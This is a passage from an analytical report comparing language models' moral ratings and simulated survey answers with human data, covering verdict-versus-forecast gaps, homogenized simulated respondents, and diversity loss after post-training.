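Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found this pattern with more people and more situations in a study published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and the researchers compared their average ratings with those of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as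 better.

The models also used few points on the scale. Across the 60 situations, one model gave 9 different scores and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This is partly because an average over hundreds of people can fall anywhere on the scale, whereas one person choosing whole numbers from −4 to 4 could use at most nine values. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, which matters for anyone who wants fine distinctions.

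Ohio State University describes the models' ratings as predictions but does not quote the prompt, which determines what the 52 differences measure. If the researchers asked the models how people would rate each situation, the differences are forecast errors, f − t. If they asked the models only to rate each situation, the differences are true differences, v − t, and a model could have known that people's ratings were milder.

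Models also exaggerate when they choose between options instead of rating them. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models share the public's overall preferences, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic, while people's are graded. Other studies find that models' ratings differ from people's in a consistent direction rather than being more extreme. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), models rated most topics in two international surveys as more acceptable than respondents did.

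A simpler measure is how often a model's label for a case matches the label most people chose. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other at a rate of 88.1%. If 88.1% is the rate at which two individual annotators agree, these similar figures overstate how well the models compare with a typical annotator, who would match the majority more often than they match another individual. Labels also leave out strength of feeling, so two judges who both call an act wrong count as agreeing even if one thinks it trivial and the other monstrous.

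### Verdicts on 144 scenarios

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent test, and it measures both correlation and error. It used 72 scenarios from the 2023 study and a reworded version of each, which changed how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was, or whether the agent meant it. The human ratings came from 727 Americans matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Four models rated each scenario from −4 to 4. The typical miss in the table is the root mean squared error over all 144 scenarios.

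| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, reworded | Squared error, original | Squared error, reworded | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Across all the scenarios, the correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 was less accurate than Qwen, a much smaller open model, because GPT-5's squared error was nearly twice as large.

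The paper calls these ratings predictions of human judgment, but the model was told to rate "how unethical or ethical the scenario is", with no mention of other people. In this report's terms, the ratings are therefore verdicts, and the errors in the table are true differences.

Dillion and colleagues also tested whether each model was harsher or more lenient than people overall. GPT-3.5 was harsher on the original scenarios, by about 0.4 points. The three other models showed no significant bias, which the researchers take as a sign that newer models may no longer have some of the problems Grizzard and colleagues reported. But this test cannot detect ratings that are more extreme than people's in both directions. If a set contained equal numbers of good and bad acts, a model that rated every good act a point higher and every bad act a point lower than people did would show no bias on average.

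The three-part formula shows that GPT-5's ratings had a different spread from people's. On the original scenarios its average was almost identical to theirs, so the shift contributed almost nothing to the squared error. Ratings between −4 and 4 cannot have a standard deviation above 4, so with a correlation of .98 the third part can be at most 2 × 4 × 4 × 0.02 = 0.64. The squared error was 0.90, so the rest must come from a difference in spread. The formula doesn't show whether GPT-5's ratings were stretched or compressed, but the findings on other OpenAI models make stretching much more likely.

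Some of the measured error is noise in the human averages. The researchers estimated this noise by repeatedly splitting their participants into two halves and comparing the halves' average ratings, which differed by 0.23 points per scenario. They use this figure to argue that a statistically significant difference between a model and people need not matter in practice, since two groups of people also differ significantly. That is a fair warning about significance tests, but the models' errors were more than noise. If the errors follow a bell curve, a typical miss of 0.75 to 1.39 points corresponds to an average miss of roughly 0.6 to 1.1, or about three to five times the difference between the two halves.

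### Forecasts for the same scenarios

Other prompts in the same study asked the models to imagine that a sample of human participants had rated the scenario, and then to describe the result. These answers are forecasts, so the study has both verdicts and forecasts for the same 144 acts. To arrive at a full distribution over the nine scale points, Dillion and colleagues compared direct estimates with repeated sampling (500 of the model's own ratings per scenario) and with three further methods:

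- Mean and standard deviation: ask for both numbers and draw a bell curve from them, cut off at the ends of the scale.
- Expanded description: ask in addition how lopsided and how peaked the distribution is, and whether it has two peaks.
- Hybrid: average the direct estimate with the bell curve.

Each cell below gives the total variation distance from people's ratings, followed by the Wasserstein distance in scale points.

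| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.61 / 1.18 | 0.54 / 1.10 | 0.63 / 1.16 | 0.61 / 1.22 |
| Direct estimate | 0.47 / 1.61 | 0.38 / 1.13 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 1.92 | 0.42 / 1.32 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.37 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.80 |
| Expanded description | 0.46 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.86 |
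| Hybrid | 0.35 / 1.03 | 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.39 / 1.15 | 0.33 / 0.90 |

As in earlier studies, repeated sampling did badly, with the largest total variation distance for every model. GPT-5's direct estimates halved the distance.

The weaker models did better when they had to supply only two numbers. Qwen gave usable direct estimates for just 81 of the 144 scenarios, and those were poor. Their total variation distance was lower than that of repeated sampling (0.55 versus 0.63), but their Wasserstein distance was much higher (1.92 versus 1.16). The direct estimates therefore misplaced fewer answers, but by about 3.5 scale points on average, compared with 1.8 for repeated sampling. These averages are the Wasserstein distance divided by the total variation distance.

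These averages don't show that the bell curve, which has at most one peak, cannot represent a public split into two opposed camps, even when its mean and standard deviation are accurate. The curve will fit best for acts that people judge alike and worst for contested questions.

Forecasts were also more accurate for the original scenarios, which came from published studies, than for the new versions. With the bell-curve method, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.65 for the originals and 0.91 for the new versions. The models' training text may have included the original scenarios or people's reactions to them.

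GPT-5's forecasts seem to have been closer to people's moral judgments than its own verdicts were. The average of a forecast cannot be off by more than the forecast's Wasserstein distance, so GPT-5's direct estimates missed people's average rating by at most 0.61 points per scenario. Its own ratings typically missed by 1.00 point. The comparison is rough because the two figures give different weight to large misses. If the forecasts were closer, at least part of any gap between them and the verdicts reflects a real difference between GPT-5's verdicts and people's judgments.

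The researchers could measure the gap directly, because their expanded prompt asks for the model's own rating and then, in the same reply, for the average rating that human participants would give. The paper does not report the difference between these answers. Analyzing it would take some care, because the model may anchor its forecast to the rating it has just given. The prompt also does not name a country, although the participants were all American, and it switches from "unethical or ethical" in the first question to "immoral or moral" in the second.

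### Family values in 32 countries

The second half of the study tests only forecasts. Dillion and colleagues took 38 questions on family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys at least 1,000 people per country, and had GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B predict the results in 32 countries. The researchers treat two of the questions as exploratory because they ask for a number, such as the ideal number of children. The survey's organisers released the data in August 2025, after both models' training had ended. However, this was the fifth edition of the family survey, so the models could have learned from earlier results.

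When the prompt named the country and asked for the average answer, GPT-4.1's forecasts correlated with the real averages at .60 and Llama's at .50. The order again reversed for accuracy, with Llama having the lower mean squared error (0.34, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4.1). Neither model had much overall bias, with GPT-4.1's forecasts averaging 0.07 points too high.

These correlations are much lower than the .97 for GPT-5's scenario ratings, but the errors are closer in size. GPT-4.1's typical error of 0.66 points on a five-point question is about 16% of the scale's length, while GPT-5's error of 1 point on the scenarios was 12.5% of a longer scale. The correlations differ so much partly because of the questions. Almost anyone can see the moral difference between rescuing a kitten and executing prisoners, and a set full of such contrasts produces a high correlation, whereas average answers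 about family life are probably much closer together.

Accuracy varied between countries. GPT-4.1's forecasts were most accurate for the United States, with a squared error of 0.25, and least accurate for Japan, at 0.84. Llama's were also least accurate for Japan (0.64) but most accurate for India (0.15) and South Africa (0.16), so accuracy was not consistently highest for rich Western countries.

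For all 32 countries together, direct estimates matched the spread of opinion best by total variation distance, while the hybrid method did best by Wasserstein distance. GPT-4.1's direct estimates had a total variation distance of 0.13 from the real answers, compared with 0.52 when it answered 500 times as if it were a random participant. Llama's distances were 0.24 and 0.55. Llama's distance was 0.37 when it played 500 real participants from each country, described by characteristics such as age, education and religion. Its answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the people it played, so even a good forecast for a country is little help in predicting any one person's answers.

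### The dispute over reworded scenarios

A model could match people on familiar scenarios by repeating associations from its training text, without working out what they mean. To test this, Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each of the 30 scenarios, enough to reverse or remove its moral point, and randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the changed versions. Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the participants, along with some rated examples, so their answers are mostly verdicts.

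People's ratings differed by 2.20 points on average between the original and changed scenarios, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people's ratings fell from .99 on the original scenarios to .53 on the changed ones, and its average error rose from 0.89 to 2.78 points. The other three models' correlations fell from at least .97 to between .46 and .64. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of wording rather than of meaning, and that researchers should not use them in place of participants.

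Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the changed scenarios made little sense. The first two rows below are examples they object to.

| Changed scenario | People's average | Standard deviation | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 0.80 | 2.14 | 3.61 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | 2.22 | −3.28 |
| Set traps to kill rats in the neighbourhood | 1.24 | 2.07 | −1.59 |
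| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its key | −0.47 | 2.04 | 3.74 |
| Ran on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | 2.68 | −3.90 |
| Campaigned to free rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 2.93 | 3.81 |

To test the objection, they had new participants rate how confusing each scenario was. Schröder and colleagues' changed scenarios averaged 2.70, compared with 1.58 for Dillion and colleagues' own reworded scenarios and about 1.45 for the originals in both studies. People also disagreed more about how moral the confusing scenarios were. If people's moral ratings are unstable, a model's poor match with them may not be due to an error in the model.

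On the study's own 72 pairs, the models' error was 0.08 points higher for the reworded versions, a difference indistinguishable from zero. On the 30 pairs by Schröder and colleagues, it was 1.08 points higher. Adjusting for how confusing people found each scenario reduced that difference to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people disagreed reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

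The reply is partly right, because confusing sentences account for some of the failure and models do well on new scenarios that a careful writer has made coherent. Models can also help identify confusing scenarios, since GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at .81 with people's ratings.

The statistical case against the rest of the criticism is weaker. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around the final estimate runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with both no remaining difference and the entire original one. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for disagreement may also remove some of what the critics wanted to measure, because people disagree about hard questions as well as badly written ones.

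The two sets of rewordings also test different things. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, so a model that relies on wording should fail on their items. Dillion and colleagues rewrote the scenarios more freely, which gave a model more textual clues that something was different. Some of the worst failures involve ordinary sentences rather than odd scenarios like the one about an imaginary mosquito, as the last four rows of the table show. For example, running a marathon on the official course is clearly not cheating.

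All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. The analysis of the 30 disputed pairs pools GPT-5 with three weaker models, so it does not show whether GPT-5 still makes these mistakes.

Such failures make the verdict gap harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini gives the honest marathon runner −3.90, presumably because it rated the original scenario, in which the runner takes a shortcut. The true difference is therefore more than 5 points, but it hardly reflects a distinctive moral view. If the model misreads the scenario in the same way when it forecasts, it will expect people to condemn the runner too, and the gap will stay small. If it makes the mistake in response to only one of the two prompts, a large gap will appear without a moral reason.

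### Larger errors where people disagree

Models' ratings are farther from the average human rating when people disagree more, even on clear scenarios. Dillion and colleagues combined their 144 scenarios with the 60 from the earlier study and related each model's error to the standard deviation of people's ratings. Each extra point of standard deviation was associated with 1.04 more points of error, or 0.69 after controlling for how confusing people found the scenario.

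Noise in the human averages explains little of the effect. If two halves of a sample differ by 0.23 points, the full sample's average should be off by about half that, or 0.12 points. This estimate applies to a scenario with a standard deviation of about 1.35, which was typical of the 144 scenarios. If the standard deviation were one point higher, the error would grow by less than 0.1 points.

Firm verdicts are a more likely cause. A model that rates an act −4 will be close to the average human rating if nearly everyone condemns the act, but far from it if people are divided. The same is true of firm answers to yes-or-no questions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports the same decline in agreement on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Models also seem reluctant to express doubt where people would. In *Who gets the kidney?*, Fetzer (2026) describes a Penn State University study in which leading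 models chose between patients who needed the same organ. The models prioritized different attributes than people had in earlier studies, and they showed little of people's indecision about hard cases.

The larger errors on contested questions, where a model's independent verdict would be most interesting, are errors in verdicts, v − t. They would produce larger verdict gaps even if every forecast were perfect, and a researcher might welcome them as signs of independent judgment. But the forecasts may also be worse on these questions. The models' estimates of the standard deviation correlated at only .32 to .53 with the real figures, so the models were only moderately good at identifying which scenarios divide people. GPT-5 was less confident in its own rating on scenarios that divided people, and its direct estimates were less accurate where its confidence was low, although confidence did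 not reliably predict error across models.

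## Do models overstate how far people agree?

When a question divides people, a forecast can overstate their agreement in two ways. It can be overconfident, predicting too large a share for one answer, such as 95% approval of an act that 70% approve of. It can also homogenize opinion by leaving out minority and extreme answers, which can happen even when the average is right, as in the earlier example of a split public.

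Overconfidence changes f, the forecast share of people who approve, so it directly changes the verdict gap, v − f. Homogenization may not change f, and a researcher who reduces the answers to "approve" and "disapprove" may never notice it.

### A simulated copy of a survey panel

An experiment from September 2026 found both faults. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), researchers had a language model answer as each participant in three surveys of American adults. The surveys, from January, March and April 2026, had samples of 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people.

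Each prompt described one real person using facts such as age, income, religious attendance and 2024 vote, along with 71 further items from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. It also included a short commentary by GPT-5.1 on what these facts might imply. The model answered the survey one question at a time, in the same language and question order as that person, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the respondents in all three surveys, and GPT-5.1 also simulated those in the January survey.

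Counting the simulated respondents' answers gives a forecast, so the errors are forecast errors, f − t. The researchers simulated individuals to see which people and questions the model got wrong, though they knew that a model's estimate for a whole population is usually more accurate. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test against 996 Americans in which simulating individuals from demographic profiles produced three times the error of asking for an aggregate. The results below therefore show the errors simulated respondents make, and direct estimates could be more accurate.

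Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports an average error of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, with errors above 15 points on about 28% of them. Sampling noise explains almost none of this. Even in the smallest sample, the formula given earlier implies an expected miss of about 0.7 points on an evenly split question, though survey weighting raises that somewhat.

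On many questions the simulated public was close to unanimous when the real one was not.

| Answer | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| China's influence has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% |
| India's influence has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| Has trouble falling asleep "some days" | 36% | 77% |
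| "A little", on a question about data centers | 49% | 94% |

In five of the six rows, fewer than half of the people gave the answer that most simulated respondents chose, so the model did more than exaggerate real majorities. On trade with China, 24% of people said both countries benefit equally, 19% were not sure and 10% said the United States benefits more. Almost none of the simulated respondents gave any of these answers.

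Pew Research Center found that simulated survey responses were more homogeneous than human ones. In the simulated surveys, 47% of questions had at least one answer that nobody chose, while no question in the three human surveys did. On 77% of the simulated questions, at least one answer attracted fewer than 5% of respondents, compared with 27% of the human questions.

Simulated respondents also chose "not sure" less often than people did, 4% of the time compared with 16% on opinion questions that offered it, according to Pew Research Center. This happened even though the prompt told the model that a respondent might realistically not know about some topics. On 13 factual questions, simulated respondents were right about 80% of the time and people about half the time. When the model played someone who didn't know the answer, it nearly always chose "not sure" and almost never a wrong answer,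 so the forecast included almost no one who believed something false.

### Opposite habits in two models

On the January survey, the average error was 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the two models made quite different mistakes. Pew Research Center found that GPT-5.1 favoured the ends of scales, with answers such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus favoured middle answers such as "somewhat" or "about right". For example, 68% of people were concerned about the price of gasoline, half of them "very" and half "somewhat". Both models predicted that nearly everyone would be concerned, but GPT-5.1 predicted that most would be very concerned and Opus predicted that most would be somewhat concerned.

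| Opinion | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 100% | 70% |
| Their side has been losing more often than winning in politics | 63% | 100% | 63% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 57% | 25% |

Opus was almost exactly right about the first two opinions, and GPT-5.1 about the third. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), both models ran at a low reasoning setting and received the same kinds of profiles, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves.

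Opus's tendency to choose middle answers had exceptions. The surveys listed 13 national issues, and people chose "very big problem" more often than the simulated respondents did on only four of them. The tendency was clearer on questions about Donald Trump's character. When asked whether he keeps his promises, 56% of people chose one of the two extreme answers, "very well" or "not at all well", compared with 8% of simulated respondents.

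The same correction cannot fix both models, because moving some answers from the middle of the scale to the ends would often improve Opus's forecasts and worsen GPT-5.1's. Researchers also cannot assume that later models no longer overstate agreement. In the test of GPT-6-sol described earlier, simulated people with matching demographics still gave identical answers far more often than real people did.

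### Abortion: a right total and a missing minority

The January survey asked whether abortion should be legal. This is closer to a moral question than most in the survey, but it is still a question about law, because someone can think abortion is wrong and want it to be legal.

| | Always legal | Mostly legal | Mostly illegal | Always illegal | Legal, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% | 60% |
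| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 32% | 49% | 4% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% | 62% |

Suppose that each model, asked many times for its own view, chose one of the two "legal" answers 60% of the time. The researchers did not collect such verdicts, and real ones would probably be more consistent, but 60% equals the human figure, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Model | Verdict v | Forecast f | Benchmark t | Verdict gap v − f | True difference v − t | Forecast error f − t |
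|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 48 | 60 | +12 | 0 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 62 | 60 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GPT-5.1 would appear to be 12 points more in favour of legal abortion than the public, and Opus 2 points less, but neither difference would be real. Forecast errors would distort the gap just as much if the verdicts were firm. If both models always answered "legal", the gap between verdict and forecast would be 52 points for GPT-5.1 and 38 for Opus, while the true difference from the public would be 40 for both.

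Opus's forecast looks excellent in this table only because the table uses the total, and Opus's errors happened to cancel within each side of the debate. Opus gave 0% to the view that abortion should be illegal in all cases, which 11% of people hold, and it nearly halved the share who want it legal in all cases. These errors also barely affect the average, which is 2.27 for people and 2.24 for Opus if the answers are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. They do affect total variation distance, which is the share of answers a forecast misplaces. It is about 0.21 for Opus and 0.20 for GPT-5.1, so the two forecasts were about equally far off by this measure.

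The 11% missing from the forecast would matter to anyone studying absolute opposition to abortion. If Opus's own verdict were never "illegal in all cases", v and f would both be 0 for that answer, so the gap between them would be zero. The true difference would be −11 points, but a forecast error of the same size would hide it.

### Verdicts on 1,618 forum dilemmas

Models' own verdicts also agree more than people's do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested this on dilemmas from the Reddit forum described earlier. Because models tended to side with the narrator of the original posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a neutral story. They discarded any story GPT-4o-mini still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma.

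The main prompt told each model that it was "an impartial moral evaluator" and asked whether the person's behaviour was acceptable. The researchers asked the model once for every human judgment, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from people. Because the prompt did not mention other people's opinions, the gap between the shares measures the absolute size of the true difference, v − t, not forecast error.

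The average difference was 25 points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling the answers of several models reduced it to 22. Models were close to people when at least 90% of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the average difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pooled answers. The 2025 preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* adds that on such dilemmas even the best models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

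The dilemmas fall into five groups of nearly equal size, from those with 50–60% agreement to those with 90–100%. At the midpoint of each range, a judge who always gave the majority's answer would differ from people by 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 points, an average of 25. A judge who tossed a coin for every answer would also average 25, but the difference would rise from 5 points in the first group to 45 in the last. The GPT models' overall figure is therefore no better than either judge's, and only the breakdown by agreement shows that the models behave more like the judge who follows the majority.

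That breakdown also shows that firm verdicts account for much of the worsening on divided dilemmas. The GPT models' 34 points are less than the 45 that perfectly firm verdicts would produce, so their answers must have varied, either between attempts or between dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini's average difference rose from 25 to 34 points when the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model stick to its most probable answer. A model that always sided with the majority would have scored 25, so GPT-4o-mini must sometimes have sided with the minority at that setting.

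In two further versions of the study's prompt, the model answered as a Reddit user with a given profile, which is a forecast of sorts. The average differences were 27 and 29 points. These forecast errors are similar in size to the true differences, but readers cannot calculate the verdict gap from them because the averages ignore whether each difference was positive or negative.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the values that people and models cited into 60 types, such as honesty and privacy. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared on both top-ten lists, so the models mostly cited the same leading values as people but cited the less common ones less often. Some narrowing is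 expected because ten models answered repeatedly, while thousands of commenters each answered once or a few times. The sorting also relied on language models, and human reviewers corrected the categories.

The researchers restored much of the variety by telling the model which values to weigh. They drew a different set of weights for each answer, based on how often commenters cited each value for that kind of dilemma. This cut the average difference from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11. Evidently, the models could reach either verdict on a divided question when given different priorities. But an answer based on someone else's priorities is closer to a simulated respondent's answer than to the model's own verdict, so the improvement is not evidence that the model's own views became more like people's.

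### The "correct answer" effect in earlier models

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 psychology studies to the OpenAI model text-davinci-003, about 1,000 times each. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave the same answer every time or nearly every time. One of the six was the trolley dilemma, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The team called this the "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions without an agreed answer as though they had one.

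A model's answers can be nearly uniform without reflecting a stable view. In Park and colleagues' study, the model identified as conservative in 99.6% of attempts, but as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the order of the options.

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about moral values 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, which makes the standard deviation about 7 to 11 times smaller.

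Abdurahman and colleagues point out that repeating a question to one model is like asking one participant again and again. Both studies therefore found that models gave firm verdicts, not that they predicted that everyone would agree. The two are easy to confuse because the studies tested whether models could replace human participants, and a firm verdict is a bad forecast when it is used in place of many people's answers.

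### Post-training and the reward for the likeliest answer

The experiments by Jang and colleagues and by Grief-Albert and colleagues, described earlier, found that post-training makes a model's answers less varied. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, add evidence on when this matters. They tested 45 models on 20 sets of questions, including moral dilemmas, and scored each forecast Q against people's answers P and a uniform forecast U:

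S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) ÷ TVD(P, U)),

where TVD is total variation distance. A perfect forecast scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0. In 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more and turned into a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between disagreement and improvement, across groups of questions, was −0.94.

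Hu and colleagues then estimated that the lower variety of the post-trained models' forecasts lowered the models' scores by 1.74 points, while other effects of post-training, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.46. However, the base models' forecasts came from token probabilities and the post-trained models' from direct estimates, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the forecasting method.

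Their explanation concerns what each kind of training penalises. Pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, minimises a quantity of the form

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where p is the distribution in the data and q is the model's. If the model gives zero probability to something that occurs, the penalty is infinite. Common forms of reinforcement learning minimise the same quantity with the model's distribution in first place, so leaving out a possibility costs little as long as the answers that remain are good ones. The abortion forecasts illustrate the difference. Treating the survey as the data, Opus's 0% for a view held by 11% of people makes the first penalty infinite, while the second is only about 0.17. The survey was not a training target, so the numbers illustrate only the asymmetry.

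How much variety a model's answers lose in post-training depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of post-training. Think had already lost its variety after training on example answers, while Instruct kept more at that stage and lost it during training on preferences. The paper attributes Think's early loss to narrow examples, written by two closely related models. It measures variety in general, so it cannot show which opinions a model has lost.

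Simulated respondents can also overstate agreement because each one gives the most likely answer for its profile. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes. A model that answers yes for all of them is right 60% of the time. A model that answers yes for a random 60% and no for the rest forecasts the group perfectly but is right about individuals only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Rewarding accuracy about individuals therefore rewards overstating agreement within groups. This could explain why 98% of simulated respondents said that China gains more from trade, when only 42% of real respondents did. That was the most common answer overall, and if it was also the most likely answer for nearly every profile, nearly every simulated respondent would give it. "Not sure" is rarely the most likely answer for any profile, so almost no simulated respondent would give it. The explanation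 does not account for why GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of scales and Opus the middle.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found this trade-off between accuracy and spread in practice. General post-training halved the spread of simulated answers and hardly improved accuracy. Further training on survey data improved accuracy but reduced the spread more. The most accurate model gave the real respondent's answer 57.9% of the time and kept half of the human spread. On one question about whether an act is ever justifiable, a model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a 10-point scale.

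However, training on survey answers does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on three opinion surveys, measuring how often two answers to the same question match. On every survey, three of the models gave matching answers more often than people did. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human rate on the typical question. The prompts described a demographic group, so the training data could include different answers from people with the same description, which may have taught the models how much answers vary. A small amount of suitable data corrected most of the fault, so the original training had not made it permanent.

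### Unrepresentative text and opinions that move

Abdurahman and colleagues note that training text comes mainly from Western, educated people writing in English, and that models resemble people less in populations that differ more from this group. The text also contains little from people who have no opinion on a subject or have never thought about it, which may be another reason for the shortage of "not sure" answers.

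*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Before any training on opinions, the base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of political questions, but it recognised which answer a named group would give on only 13%. Training on one side's answers made the model's own answers more one-sided. The researchers then trained it to recognise groups' answers, which raised recognition to 64%, but its own answers stayed one-sided, at 90%. A model's default opinion can therefore change separately from its knowledge of other people's opinions, and a model with very lopsided verdicts can still learn to forecast disagreement.

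Unrepresentative text better explains why a forecast leans in the wrong direction than why it overstates agreement. A skewed sample can still contain plenty of disagreement, and it makes agreement look too high only if the people missing from it are mostly those who disagree with the majority.

Opinion also changes after a model's training data end. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), simulated approval of Trump's performance as president was 46% in both January and April 2026, while real approval was 37% and then 34%. Real approval had last been as high as the simulated figure in February 2025, when it was 47%. The simulation also overstated support for US strikes on Iran, which began in February 2026 (48% simulated, 36% real), and understated acceptance of immigration officers covering their faces (17% simulated, 38% real).

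Old data cannot explain most of the error, though. The three surveys included more than 120 questions from earlier years. The average error on these questions was 12 points, the same as for all questions, and did not depend on how much opinion had changed. If old data were the main problem, the error should have been much smaller on questions where opinion had barely changed.

### Direct estimates can have the opposite fault

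Models that state percentages for a whole population often spread them too evenly, as the entropy figures given earlier showed, and so understate agreement. Hu and colleagues found that even the best direct estimates were only modestly accurate. The top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, which means its error was about 59% of a uniform forecast's. The score doesn't measure whether a forecast was too even or too concentrated, so a researcher has to compare the forecast's spread with that of people's answers.

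Whether a model overstates or understates agreement affects the gap between its verdict and its forecast. Suppose that 80% of people approve of an act and that the model has a firm verdict on it. The model might overstate agreement and forecast 98% approval, or understate it and forecast 65%.

| Model's verdict | v | True difference v − t | Gap with overconfident forecast (f = 98) | Gap with flat forecast (f = 65) |
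|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always approves | 100 | +20 | +2 | +35 |
| Never approves | 0 | −80 | −98 | −65 |

When the model sides with the majority, an overconfident forecast makes its verdict look almost identical to public opinion, and a flat forecast makes it look more distinctive than it is. These effects reverse when the model sides with the minority. An overconfident forecast then makes it look as if almost no one agrees with the model, even when one person in five does.

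## Do models exaggerate the differences between groups?

Researchers often want to forecast the opinions of one group, such as Republicans, Nigerians or young women, rather than those of a whole public. Such forecasts can caricature the group through two measurable errors. The model overstates how much groups differ from each other and understates how much people within each group differ.

Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B approve of an act, and a model forecasts 20% and 80%. The model has tripled the difference between the groups, from 20 points to 60. It has also understated the variety of answers within each group by a third. The usual measure of variety for yes-or-no answers is the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share who approve, and it is 0.24 in both real groups but 0.16 in both forecasts.

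If the groups are the same size, the national figure reveals neither error, because

variance in the population = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' shares.

The variance in people's answers is 0.24 within groups plus 0.01 between them, while in the forecast it is 0.16 within groups plus 0.09 between them. Both add up to 0.25, which describes an evenly divided public. On yes-or-no questions, exaggerating the differences between groups and understating the disagreement within them tend to occur together, because moving groups further apart on either side of 50% makes each one look more united. On graded questions the two errors can occur separately, since a model can predict two groups' averages correctly and still give every member of a group the same answer.

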